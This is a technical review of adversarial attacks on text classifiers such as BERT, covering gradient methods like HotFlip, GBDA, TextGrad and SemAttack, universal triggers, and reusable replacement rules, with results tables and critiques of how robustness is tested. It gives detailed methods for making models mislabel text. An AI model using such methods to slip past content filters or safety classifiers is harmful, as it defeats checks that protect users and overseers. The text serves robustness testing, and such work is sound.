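The gradient of the loss at $(1,1)$ is $(0.2, 0.1)$. Candidate A is at $(1.5, 2)$, so its displacement is $(0.5, 1)$ and the estimated change in loss is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.1 = 0.2$. Candidate B is at $(4,1)$, so its displacement is $(3,0)$ and the estimate is $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. If the loss $L$ is cross-entropy, the model's confidence in the correct label is $e^{-L}$.

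| Word | Estimated change in loss | True change | True confidence in the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current word | – | – | 67% |
| Candidate A | +0.2 | +0.175 | 56% |
| Candidate B | +0.6 | −0.3 | 90% |

The estimate ranks B above A and predicts that B will cut the model's confidence in the correct answer to 37%, which would change the label in a two-label task. B actually raises that confidence. The estimate leaves out the squared term, which is only 0.025 for A but 0.9 for B, because B is six times as far away in that direction. Image attacks mostly avoid this problem because their steps are tiny, but the distance between two words' vectors can be large even for synonyms. An attack can guard against this error by running the few candidates with the best estimates through the model and keeping the one that raises the loss most.

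The gradient changes after every swap, so HotFlip recalculates it each time. It uses beam search, which keeps the best few partly edited texts at each step and extends all of them. With a beam of 10 and five edits, this takes about 50 forward and 50 backward passes. The same search would take about 700,000 forward passes if it instead tried every single-character change in a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet.

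Ebrahimi and colleagues first attacked a character-level network trained on AG News. HotFlip made the network assign a wrong label with at least 90% confidence to more than 90% of texts. When the required confidence was 50%, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in one text switched the label from World to Science/Technology. Crowd workers labelled 600 news items, half of them altered. Their median accuracy was 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on the altered items, so the typos evidently had little effect on readers' understanding.

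The word-level version did far worse. It attacked a convolutional network trained on SST, the film-review collection that SST-2 comes from. Each replacement had to have the same part of speech as the original word and a word-vector cosine similarity to it above 0.8. The attack could not replace function words such as "the" or swap one form of a word for another. With one or two replacements per text, it succeeded on 41 reviews, or 2% of those the network had classified correctly. One successful attack changed "a good name for a movie" to "a terrific name for a movie" in an otherwise scathing review. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not ask people to check the word-level examples.

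Looser limits raise the success rate a lot. In a later comparison on five-star Yelp reviews, word-level HotFlip fooled BERT on 71.5% of texts but changed 14.9% of the words. HotFlip also needs a new search for every text, a drawback that *White-to-Black* (2019) points out. Universal triggers avoid this repeated search because the same short string causes errors when added to many different texts.

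### Ranking words by their gradients

Gradients can also show which words to change first, and leave the choice of replacement to another method. Yoo and Qi do this in A2T, an attack they designed to be cheap enough for use during training. They score the importance of word $x_i$ as

$$I(x_i) = \|\nabla_{e_i} L\|_1,$$

the sum of the absolute values of the gradient at that word's vector. A gradient of $(0.2, 0.1)$ gives a score of 0.3 and one of $(-0.4, 0.3)$ gives 0.7, so the attack would try the second word first. TextFooler instead deletes each word in turn and measures the fall in confidence, which takes one forward pass per word.

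On long texts the saving is large. Yoo and Qi attacked a BERT classifier on 1,000 IMDB reviews and timed three versions:

| Attack | Time for 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17,268 seconds |
| TextFooler with gradient ranking | 8,760 seconds |
| A2T | 5,988 seconds |

The attacks in the first two rows differ only in how they rank the words, so gradient ranking halved the time. The rest of A2T's advantage probably comes mostly from its smaller sentence encoder.

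The score measures how sensitive the loss is to a word, but it doesn't show which replacement would raise the loss. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, notes that ignoring the gradient's direction makes a replacement's effect hard to predict, but it also notes that attacks that rank words by gradient perform about as well as those that rank them in other ways. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) recommends trying words in order of importance when time is short or texts are long, and using slower searches otherwise.

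BERT splits rare words into pieces, each with its own vector, so an attack also needs a rule for combining their gradients. Yoo and Qi take the average. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), which uses gradient ranking to detect adversarial texts, takes the sum, so that words with many pieces count for more. If a word has three pieces that score 0.2 each, the average is 0.2 and the sum is 0.6. A one-piece word that scores 0.3 would rank above it by average but below it by sum. A test report should state which rule the attack used.

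Recent gradient attacks on classifiers mostly use this kind of ranking. *Breaking BERT* tries to make a Twitter sentiment classifier label negative tweets as neutral or positive. It ranks the words by gradient and tries synonyms for the top word until the label changes. If none works, it keeps the synonym that leaves the model least confident that the tweet is negative, then moves on to the next word. *WADBERT* tests five attacks on a web-request detector, and a version of A2T with candidates from BERT had the highest success rate on both datasets. The paper suggests gradient ranking as a possible reason, but the attacks also differed in their candidates and filters, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the ranking.

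An attack can also use the gradient to choose among synonyms. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020) reports that this made its attack about 20 times faster than the fastest earlier one, with a similar success rate.

### GBDA: a search over word probabilities

HotFlip makes one swap at a time, and an early swap can leave no later swaps that complete the attack. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduces GBDA, which instead adjusts the probability of every word at every position together. GBDA uses a table of scores with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. At first, the original token in each row has a much higher score than the others.

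An attack can give the model a mixture of tokens by feeding it a weighted average of their vectors. If "film" has the vector $(1,1)$ and probability 0.8, and "movie" has the vector $(2,1)$ and probability 0.2, the average is $(1.2, 1)$. No word has this vector, but the model can still compute a loss and a gradient for it. The gradient shows which probabilities to raise and which to lower.

A plain average has a weakness, because a mixture might fool the model when none of its words would. GBDA therefore uses the Gumbel-softmax, which produces random mixtures that are close to single tokens. Let $\Theta_{i,j}$ be the score of token $j$ at position $i$, and $g_{i,j}$ a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. The weight of the token in the mixture is

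$$\tilde\pi_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left((\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/T\right)}{\sum_v \exp\left((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\right)}.$$

The temperature $T$ sets how close the mixture comes to a single token. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, and the random numbers added to them are 0.1 and 1.5. The totals are 2.1 and 2.5, so the token with the lower score gets the larger weight in this draw. At $T = 1$ the weights are 0.40 and 0.60, and at $T = 0.1$ they are 0.02 and 0.98. Over many draws, the fraction in which each token gets the largest weight approaches its probability, and the formula is still smooth enough to have a gradient.

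The attack adjusts the scores to minimise the average, over random draws, of

$$\max\left(\phi_y - \max_{k\neq y}\phi_k + \kappa,\ 0\right) + \lambda_{lm}\,\mathrm{NLL} + \lambda_{sim}\,(1 - R).$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the model's raw score for label $k$, before conversion into a confidence, and $y$ is the correct label. The first term falls to zero once a wrong label leads by a margin of $\kappa$. NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the text under a language model, which is high when the wording is improbable. $R$ is BERTScore, which matches each token of the original with the most similar token of the altered text, using vectors that depend on context. The two weights $\lambda$ set how much fluency and similarity count.

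After 100 rounds of adjustment, GBDA draws up to 100 complete texts from the final probabilities and stops at the first that fools the model. On AG News, this cut BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%, a success rate of 97.4%. On IMDB, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 3.0%, a success rate of 96.8%. The average sentence-encoder similarity between original and altered texts was 0.82 on AG News and 0.92 on IMDB. Guo and colleagues don't report the share of words changed or any human ratings.

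GBDA's samples show that the fluency term keeps the text readable but does not preserve its meaning. Without the term, a news item about Turkey's talks to join the European Union contained the strings "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage". With it, the item contained real words, but the talks were now with Barcelona. The correct topic was still World, although the item was false. Another sample comes from MNLI, a task of classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence said that pesticide levels should not exceed official limits. GBDA changed "no assigned value" in the second sentence to "varying assigned value", and BERT's answer changed from contradiction to entailment, which is arguably right for the new sentence.

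GBDA treats fluency and similarity as penalties, so a large enough gain in fooling the model can outweigh them. The choice of weights therefore affects the success rate. In a later comparison, *TextGrad* set GBDA's similarity weight to 200 on AG News because smaller values produced very poor texts. GBDA's success rate was then only 70.3%. The setups in *TextGrad* and the GBDA paper also differ in other ways, but the weight probably explains much of the gap between the success rates they report for GBDA.

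*Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) had already applied the same relaxation to older text classifiers. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) also uses it, to search over pieces of words, and adds a penalty for text that looks different from the original.

### TextGrad: choosing positions and replacements together

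GBDA considers the whole vocabulary at every position and sets no limit on the number of changes. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) restricts both. For each position $i$, a variable $z_i$ between 0 and 1 gives the probability of changing the word there. The variables $u_{i1}, \dots, u_{im}$, which must sum to 1, give the probability of each of $m$ candidate replacements. The sum of all the $z_i$ can be at most $k$, the limit on changes. The candidates come from a masked language model that sees the original word, and antonyms are removed using WordNet.

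Each round has four steps:

1. Draw 20 sets of edits at random, according to the current probabilities.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss for each edited text and average the results.
3. Move the probabilities a short way in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Adjust them to the nearest values that satisfy the limits.

If the third step leaves two candidates with values of 0.9 and 0.5, for example, the fourth subtracts 0.2 from each to give 0.7 and 0.3. Because the attack draws edits before it calculates the gradient, the model receives only real tokens, not mixtures of them. The loss combines a margin term like GBDA's with a penalty for words that are unlikely under a masked language model. Once an edit causes a misclassification, the margin term is zero and only the fluency penalty affects the search.

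After 20 rounds, the attack draws 20 texts and keeps the most fluent one that fools the classifier. If none does, it starts again from different probabilities, up to ten times. On SST-2, with changes limited to 25% of the words, it fooled BERT on 93.5% of texts. Without restarts the rate was 90.3%, and without restarts or random sampling it was 78.3%.

Hou and colleagues also ran a greedy search that used the same candidates but no gradients. This comparison isolates the effect of gradients better than other available comparisons, which also change the candidates.

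| Test against BERT | Greedy search | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, up to 25% of words | 87.8% | 93.5% |
| SST-2, up to 5% of words | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| AG News, up to 25% of words | 60.4% | 74.5% |

The advantage on SST-2 is largest, in relative terms, under the tightest limit, where a wasted edit costs most.

The human check is much less favourable. Four people labelled the sentiment of altered versions of 100 SST-2 texts on which both TextGrad and BAE had succeeded, without seeing the original labels. On average, they gave the original label to 43.5% of TextGrad's texts and 39.8% of BAE's, while guessing between the two possible labels would have matched about half the time. The edits had therefore changed the sentiment for people as well as for BERT more often than not. The 93.5% measures how well the search exploits its candidates, but is only weak evidence of how often BERT fails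 on valid adversarial examples.

### SemAttack: limiting the search to a semantic space

In Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *SemAttack*, the search moves freely among vectors but can only end on words from an approved set. The paper calls such a set a semantic space and defines three kinds:

| Space | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Typo | Misspellings that a reader can still recognise |
| Knowledge | WordNet synonyms with the most frequent part of speech in the set |
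| Contextual | Words whose BERT vectors lie near the original's in a similar context |

To build the contextual space, Wang and colleagues ran BERT on up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each common word and stored the word's vector from each sentence. A word's vector depends on its context, so "experienced" is near "skilled" and "trained" in "experienced sales rep", and near "encountered" and "saw" in "what I've experienced here". Using these vectors should avoid many of the wrong-sense synonyms that an attack gets when it pools all of a word's senses in WordNet. The attack can also combine the three spaces.

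The search adds a shift $e^*$ to the original vectors and uses gradients to minimise

$$\|e^*\|_p + c \cdot g(x'),$$

where the first term is the size of the shift, $g$ is low when the model gives the wrong answer, and $c$ weighs one against the other. After each step, the attack replaces every shifted vector with the nearest word in its approved set. Suppose the original word is at $(1,1)$ and the only approved replacement is at $(1.5, 2)$. A shift to $(1.1, 1.2)$ leaves the vector closest to the original word, so the text stays the same. A shift to $(1.4, 1.6)$ brings it closer to the replacement, and the word changes. Penalising large shifts therefore keeps most of the text intact.

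Against BERT on Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars, the attack had a success rate of 42.4% with the typo space alone, 84.6% with the knowledge space and 91.3% with the contextual space. Combining all three gave 97.6%, with 4.3% of the words changed. This attack was untargeted, so moving a review from one star to two counted as a success. The targeted attack, which had to move the rating to the opposite end of the scale, succeeded on 93.8% of reviews and changed 10.2% of the words. On SNLI, another set of sentence pairs for inference, the untargeted attack succeeded on 92.6% and changed 15.6% of the words.

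In the human check, people chose the correct label for 95.6% of unaltered Yelp texts and 93.9% of altered ones. The test used 50 texts of each kind and offered only two choices, the true label and the attacker's target, which was usually the opposite sentiment. A reader who thought a one-star review now deserved three stars would still have picked one star, so the edits rarely reversed the sentiment but may have weakened it. Five people also rated the quality of the altered texts from 1 to 5. SemAttack averaged 3.52 and BERT-ATTACK averaged 3.51.

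### What white-box access buys and costs

The next table lists the main results. The success rates come from different datasets with different limits on the edits, so they cannot be used to rank the attacks.

| Attack | Victim model and dataset | Success rate | Share changed | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, characters | Character network, AG News | Over 90% | 4.18% of characters | Accuracy 85.7%, against 87.5% on originals |
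| HotFlip, words | Convolutional network, SST | 2% | One or two words | None |
| GBDA | BERT, AG News | 97.4% | Not given | None |
| TextGrad | BERT, SST-2 | 93.5% | Up to 25% of words | 43.5% kept their label |
| SemAttack | BERT, Yelp with five ratings | 97.6% | 4.3% of words | 93.9% correct on targeted examples, with two choices |

A tester with access to gradients can find more failures with the same candidates, as the comparison with greedy search shows. White-box attacks therefore suit developers who want to know how badly their own classifier can fail. The results probably overstate what an outsider could do without access to the model's internals.

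Gradients speed up the ranking of words in long texts, but the more thorough gradient-based searches can be slow because they need many backward passes. On the short texts of SST-2, Hou and colleagues measured an average of 3.7 seconds per text for TextGrad and 11.4 for GBDA, compared with 1.0 for TextFooler, which doesn't use gradients. Backward passes also take more memory than predictions do.

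Another limitation is that every part of the loss must have a gradient. A part-of-speech check or a dictionary lookup has none, so an attack has to apply it before or after the search, or replace it with a smooth penalty. GBDA's fluency penalty also requires a language model that splits text into the same tokens as the victim model. Guo and colleagues trained one for BERT. Hou and colleagues had none for the two other models they tested, so they could not run the attack on them.

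Splitting text into tokens can also undo an edit. GBDA might choose the tokens "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the victim model's tokenizer would split that word into "juic" and "y". This happened to about 2% of tokens. Guo and colleagues therefore converted each result back into text and split it again before counting a success, and any white-box test should do the same.

The basic methods seem to have changed little since 2022. The survey of earlier work in *PivotAttack* (March 2026) still gives HotFlip, GBDA and TextGrad as its examples of white-box attacks.

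### When gradients make a weak model look robust

A gradient attack can fail because the model is robust or because its gradients are useless as a guide. Extreme confidence can make them useless. In a two-label classifier whose raw scores differ by $d$ in favour of the correct label, the confidence is $p = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, and the loss changes with $d$ at a rate of $-(1-p)$. For $d = 4$, the confidence is 98.2% and the rate is −0.018. If the developer multiplies all the scores by 10, every label stays the same, but the gap becomes 40 and the rate with respect to the original $d$ shrinks to about $-4 \times 10^{-17}$. Gradients that small are easily lost to rounding. Attacks that rely on confidence scores have the same problem. An edit that cuts the original gap from 4 to 3 would have lowered the confidence from 98.2% to 95.3%, but after the multiplication both values round to 100%.

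Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, with the MR film-review sentences. The model's accuracy under TextFooler was 17.8%. It rose to 54.4% when they rescaled the model's scores to make it overconfident, although the rescaling changed none of its predictions on any text. TextFooler uses confidence scores, so this experiment does not directly measure the effect on gradient attacks, but the cause is the same. GBDA and TextGrad calculate their margins from raw scores, which should make them less vulnerable to this problem.

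A model can also become overconfident by accident. One training method meant to improve robustness includes a step that rescales gradients, which made the model almost certain of every answer, so its accuracy under TextFooler appeared to rise to 56.5%. To correct this, Raina and colleagues divide the raw scores by a temperature that makes the model's confidence match its real accuracy on labelled examples. They run the attack on the corrected model, then test the resulting texts on the original. This brought accuracy under attack back down to 17.8% for the deliberately rescaled model and to 18.4% for the accidentally overconfident one. They recommend the correction for every robustness test. It did not work for an underconfident model, so they had to search for the temperature at which the attack lowered accuracy most.

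A developer can also make gradients misleading on purpose. Adding a small function to a model can change its gradients a lot while barely changing its output. For example, $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 10. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, used this principle to disguise a BERT sentiment classifier. They trained a small second network to give all labels nearly equal scores while having large gradients at function words such as "of" and "the", and added its output to BERT's. The combined model made the same prediction as the original on 99% of texts. A function word had the largest gradient in 13.9% of texts before the change and 97.2% after it. HotFlip then edited function words first and needed more edits to change the label. This disguise does not affect methods that work without gradients.

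*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains that the clearest sign of a misleading white-box result is a black-box attack that succeeds where the white-box attack fails, since an attacker with more information should not do worse. Hou and colleagues' results show this pattern for a BERT model hardened with ASCC, a method that trains on mixtures of synonym vectors. On SST-2, GBDA fooled the hardened model on only 27.7% of texts, compared with 85.7% for ordinary BERT. TextFooler, which has no access to gradients, fooled the hardened model on 83.5%, and TextGrad fooled it on 92.0%. GBDA may have failed because it computes gradients on mixtures of word vectors, which is close to what ASCC trains the model to resist. A tester who had run only GBDA would have concluded that the training worked.

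Image classifiers have the same problem. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradients that misled the attacks. Researchers later turned the paper's list of warning signs into a standard check, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that a defence can pass the check even when its apparent robustness comes from misleading gradients. A white-box test of a text classifier should therefore include at least one attack that does not use gradients, run on the same texts and with the same candidates and limits as the gradient-based attack, and report the accuracy under whichever attack lowers it most.

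## Turning white-box edits into rules for black-box models

The edit that a gradient attack finds is a change of wording, so anyone can try it on another model. Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2020), who worked on model risk at the US bank Wells Fargo, built a test on this idea in *Model Robustness with Text Classification*. They used gradients to find edits that fooled one classifier, turned those edits into rules such as "replace 'good' with 'fantastic' before a noun", and applied the rules to two other classifiers. This is a transfer attack in which the first classifier is the surrogate model. It combines universal triggers with semantically equivalent adversarial rules, both from earlier work.

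### Universal triggers

A universal trigger is a short string that pushes a classifier towards a chosen wrong label when someone adds it to almost any text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, start with a neutral string such as "the the the" and place it in front of a batch of texts. They then replace its tokens in turn, choosing for each position the token whose vector $e'$ gives

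$$\arg\min_{e'}\ (e'-e)\cdot\nabla_e L(\tilde y).$$

Here $e$ is the current token's vector, $\tilde y$ is the label the attacker wants, and the gradient is an average over the batch. The product is HotFlip's first-order estimate of the change in loss. HotFlip picks the largest value because its loss measures error on the correct label, while Wallace and colleagues pick the smallest because their loss measures error on $\tilde y$.

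The search produced the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" against a recurrent network trained on film reviews. Adding it to the start of positive reviews cut the network's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger cut accuracy to 46%, and a ten-word trigger cut it to 13%. Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words from the search because adding "amazing" to a negative review changes the opinion it expresses.

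These triggers leave the original review intact, but the added string is gibberish, so the result is not a valid adversarial example. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, tried to fix this by allowing only common part-of-speech patterns, such as adverb, adjective, noun, and by penalising strings that GPT-2 considers improbable. One of the resulting triggers, "irredeemably disgusting garbage", is grammatical, but a positive review that opens with it no longer has a clear label. The method cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to as little as 4%. Putting "bad bad bad" in front of them cut it to 38%, so the trigger's own sentiment probably accounts for much of the effect.

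### Semantically equivalent adversarial rules

Replacing words avoids the problem of an added string. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, find replacement rules without gradients, in four steps:

1. Translate each sentence into Portuguese and French and back to produce paraphrases, and keep those that change the victim model's answer.
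2. Turn each change into several possible rules. If "What color is it?" became "Which color is it?", the rules include What → Which, What color → Which color, and What [noun] → Which [noun].
3. Discard any rule that preserves meaning in fewer than 90% of the sentences it applies to. What → Which fails because it produces "Which is he doing?"
4. Select a small set of rules that cause many errors in different sentences, and have a person reject the bad ones.

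The automatic check of meaning in these steps uses the score

$$S(x,x') = \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(x'\mid x)}{P(x\mid x)}\right),$$

where $P(x'\mid x)$ is the probability that translating $x$ there and back gives $x'$. Dividing by the probability of getting $x$ itself makes the scores of different sentences comparable. Ribeiro and colleagues set the minimum score at 0.0008, the value that best matched crowd workers' judgements. A paraphrase can therefore pass even if it is 1,250 times less probable than the original sentence, which is one reason for the human check at the end.

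For a simple sentiment classifier, changing "is" to "was" flipped 4% of the correct predictions, and changing "movie" to "film" flipped 2%. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with graduate-level training in machine learning or language processing to write up to ten rules each. Their rules flipped 3.3% of the correct predictions on average, while the automatic rules that the same people accepted flipped 10.9%. They took 5.4 minutes to check the automatic rules and 12.9 minutes to write their own. The method works only on single sentences because the translation models were too inaccurate on long texts.

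Some other "universal" rules are not designed to preserve the text. *Universal Rules for Fooling Deep Neural Networks based Text Classification* (Li, Vargas and Sakurai, 2019) inserts up to four strings that resemble misspellings.

### How Singh and colleagues find their edits

Singh and colleagues take the gradient search from universal triggers and the idea of general replacement rules from Ribeiro and colleagues. Their trigger search accepts only words with a given part of speech. To replace an adjective that comes before a noun, the attack then works as follows:

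1. Tag the parts of speech in the review and find every pair of an adjective and a noun.
2. From the adjectives found by the trigger search, keep those with the same polarity as the original, meaning that both are favourable or both unfavourable.
3. Keep those whose GloVe vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.45 to the original adjective's vector.
4. Try each remaining adjective in the review and note which ones change the classifier's label.
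5. Hide the adjective from BERT and keep only replacements to which BERT gives a probability above 0.001 in that position.

One of their examples is a negative review of a set of speakers, which includes the sentence "I bought these to have additional sound outside." For "additional", 16 words pass the polarity and similarity checks. They include "extra" and "numerous", but also "likely" and "few". Singh and colleagues list four replacements that change the label, with these probabilities from BERT:

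| Replacement for "additional" | BERT's probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| extra | 1.442% | Kept |
| full | 0.021% | Rejected |
| total | 0.00521% | Rejected |
| many | 0.00376% | Rejected |

The threshold is 0.001, or 0.1%, so "extra" passes easily, while "full" reaches only about a fifth of it. The filter makes the right choice here, because "many sound" is ungrammatical and "full sound" describes the quality of the sound, not an additional source of it. But predictions for a hidden word reflect only how well a word fits the context. Only the polarity test and a GloVe threshold check meaning, and that threshold is so loose that "few" passed as a substitute for "additional".

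These percentages come from BERT, not the victim model. For the victim model, Singh and colleagues report a different edit to the same review. Changing "the only good thing" to "the only useful thing" lowered the model's confidence that the review was negative from 63.1% to 47.2%, which switched the label to positive.

The insertion attack searches for adverb-adjective pairs. If the adjective in a pair is similar enough to one in the review, the attack puts the pair's adverb before the review's adjective. Adding "highly" before "trustworthy" in the complaint "Why doesn't anybody sell trustworthy products anymore?" lowered the model's confidence in the negative label from 91.2% to 47.5%.

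Singh and colleagues then turn the successful replacements into general rules. If "good reception" became "fantastic reception" in one review, the rule good [noun] → fantastic [noun] makes the same replacement before any noun in any review. Applying the rules to another model requires neither its gradients nor a search through its answers.

### Results on three classifiers

The test set contained 18,376 positive and 18,376 negative Amazon reviews of electronics. Singh and colleagues searched for edits on a convolutional neural network (CNN), which detects short word patterns. They then applied the rules to an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads words in sequence, and to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with half as many layers.

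The CNN's original accuracy was 90.1%. The next table shows its accuracy under each type of white-box edit.

| Edit | CNN accuracy |
|---|---|
| Replace the adjective in an adverb–adjective pair | 87.6% |
| Replace the adverb in an adverb–adjective pair | 87.9% |
| Replace the adjective in an adjective–noun pair | 86.2% |
| Replace the noun in an adjective–noun pair | 87.2% |
| Replace the verb in a verb–noun pair | 88.7% |
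| Replace the noun in a verb–noun pair | 89.2% |
| Insert an adverb before an adjective | 87.2% |
| Insert an adjective after an adverb | 86.2% |

The six kinds of replacement lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on average. The most damaging one lowered it by 3.9 points, or about 1,400 more errors on the 36,752 test reviews.

The transfer test combined the replacement rules and varied the number of words changed:

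| Words changed | CNN (white-box) | LSTM (rules) | DistilBERT (rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1% | 89.1% | 93% |
| 1 | 87.4% | 86.1% | 92% |
| 2 | 85.9% | 85.2% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 84.9% | 88.4% |

With three changes, DistilBERT lost 4.6 points, slightly more than the 4.4 the CNN lost to the white-box attack. One change had much less effect on DistilBERT than on the other two models. Singh and colleagues attribute this to how DistilBERT combines each word with its context, but they did not test that explanation. They also say DistilBERT's losses match the white-box results after four changes, though their table stops at three.

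The edits transfer, but they cause few errors. DistilBERT's drop in accuracy from 93% to 88.4% corresponds to an attack success rate of about 5%. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because changing "good" to "fantastic" can also correct the label of a positive review that the model had misclassified, which offsets some of the new errors. Even so, TextFooler reached a much higher rate, 85%, against BERT on IMDB, although it was tested on a different test set and could change many more words and search for a new combination in every review.

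### Do the edits preserve meaning?

Singh and colleagues describe their edits as preserving meaning and grammar, but they report no human check. The five rules they publish vary a lot:

| Rule, before any noun | Effect on meaning |
|---|---|
| nice → good | Very small |
| good → fantastic | Makes the praise stronger |
| small → tiny | Exaggerates the size |
| smooth → soft | Usually describes a different property |
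| first → second | States a different fact |

The rule "first → second" passes the filters because the two words have similar vectors, fit the same contexts and are neutral in sentiment. In most reviews, applying it would change the meaning but not the correct label, so the result is not a valid adversarial example.

An insertion can also change the meaning. One review called a navigation device "not beneficial", and the attack changed this to "not enormously beneficial". The model's confidence in the negative label fell from 75.8% to 35.1%. The new wording suggests that the device has some benefit, which the original denied. The reviewer still rates the device at zero, so the negative label remains correct and the model made a mistake, but part of its drop in confidence was reasonable.

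A rule can be harmless in one sentence but not in another. Changing "good" to "fantastic" leaves the complaint intact in "selection of a station to listen to with good reception is difficult", but it turns "a good deal of static" into "a fantastic deal of static", which is not idiomatic English. Someone therefore has to check each rule on a sample of the texts it changes.

### Problems with the formula and the test design

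The published formula for the trigger search appears to contain an error. Singh and colleagues say the search should raise the loss, which they define using the original label. But their formula, like the one from Wallace and colleagues, selects the word with the smallest estimated change in the loss.

Suppose a model gives the correct label 60% confidence, a loss of 0.51. One candidate has an estimated change in loss of +0.4, which would cut the confidence to 40%, and another has −0.3, which would raise it to 81%. The formula as printed selects the second candidate, which makes the model more confident in the right answer. Choosing the largest value or calculating the loss for the opposite label would fix this.

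The fall in accuracy suggests, but doesn't prove, that the program itself used the right sign. The attack later tries each candidate on the classifier and records those that change the predicted label, so even a badly chosen list could yield some successes.

The test also applies the rules to the dataset they came from. It shows that edits found on one model can fool another, but not that the rules work on new reviews. A stronger test would find the rules on one set of reviews and apply them to another.

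There is no comparison with ordinary synonym replacements either, so it isn't clear how much of the damage comes from the gradient search and how much from changing any three words. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) reports that 95% of the words in BERT's vocabulary could each flip at least 6.5% of AG News texts and 12.4% of MR texts when placed in the most damaging position. That count did not consider meaning, but it shows how easily an arbitrary word can change a label.

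### Larger tests of reusable edits

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, give stronger evidence that replacement rules transfer. They looked for rules using six surrogate models together and tried them on 63 models. Each rule replaces a word $w$ with a WordNet synonym $\hat w$ in texts that have a particular correct label $z$. Its strength is

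$$h(z, w\to\hat w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x\Big(g_z(x)-g_z(\hat x)+\sum_{z'\neq z}\big[g_{z'}(\hat x)-g_{z'}(x)\big]\Big),$$

where $x$ runs over the $n$ places where the rule applies in the training texts, $\hat x$ is the edited text and $g_z$ is the surrogates' average raw score for label $z$. Suppose a rule applies in two places. In one, it lowers the correct label's score by 1.0 and raises the wrong label's score by 0.5, for a total of 1.5. In the other, the changes are 0.4 and 0.1, for a total of 0.5. The rule's strength is the average, 1.0. The attack applies the strongest matching rules first, until it has changed up to 30% of the words.

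Yuan and colleagues compared these rules with PWWS, which searches for new edits in each text, and with rules based only on how often words occur with each label in the training data. The table gives the success rates.

| Test set and victim | Rules from surrogates | Rules from word counts | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, all 63 models | 69.0% | 39.6% | 69.1% |
| AG News, BERT | 33.0% | 19.7% | 33.2% |
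| MR, all 63 models | 87.7% | 79.0% | 92.0% |
| MR, BERT | 58.3% | 45.1% | 78.5% |

Neither kind of rule needed queries to the victim model, while PWWS averaged 176 queries per text on AG News and 98 on MR across all the models. On AG News, the surrogates' rules were about as successful as PWWS. The word-count rules also did well, especially on MR, so much of the models' weakness comes from patterns in the training data. The models in this comparison were trained on the same training set, and rules may transfer less well to a classifier trained on different texts.

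These success rates are much higher than those of Singh and colleagues, but the limit on changes is also much looser. In an AG News item of average length, the 30% limit allows changes to about 13 words. Yuan and colleagues report no human ratings, and their examples include "Chairman Bush" for "President Bush" and "Nortel Web Corp." for "Nortel Networks Corp." Both edits change a name or title, so the high success rates don't show how often valid adversarial examples transfer.

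Xu and colleagues include a human check, but their attack reuses words instead of complete rules. They use gradients to estimate how many texts each word can flip, then try the 50 most effective words in different positions in each new text. They discard results with low sentence similarity and prefer fluent ones. With a single replacement per text, the attack fooled BERT on 82.7% of AG News texts and 93.5% of MR texts. People judged that 87% of the altered AG News texts they rated and 93% of the MR texts had kept their label. Their average similarity ratings were 3.47 out of 5 for AG News and 4.02 for MR. Xu and colleagues took the words from the same model that they attacked, so this result does not show that the words transfer to other models, and the attack still needs to query the model for each text.

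### What reusable rules are good for

The main advantage of rules is that repeated tests need fewer queries. A search attack may need hundreds of queries per text, and it finds different edits for every model. A fixed set of rules produces the same edits each time, so a tester needs only one prediction for each edited text and can directly compare the results for two versions of a classifier.

Rules also describe a weakness in a form people can read. A developer who learns that changing "is" to "was" flips 4% of correct predictions knows what kind of training text to add. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of ways to explain language models, includes the rules of Ribeiro and colleagues for this reason. When Ribeiro's team retrained their sentiment classifier on texts edited with the accepted rules, its error rate on edited sentences fell from 12.6% to 3.4%, with almost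 no change in its ordinary accuracy. This shows that training can fix the weaknesses the rules describe, but not that it fixes others.

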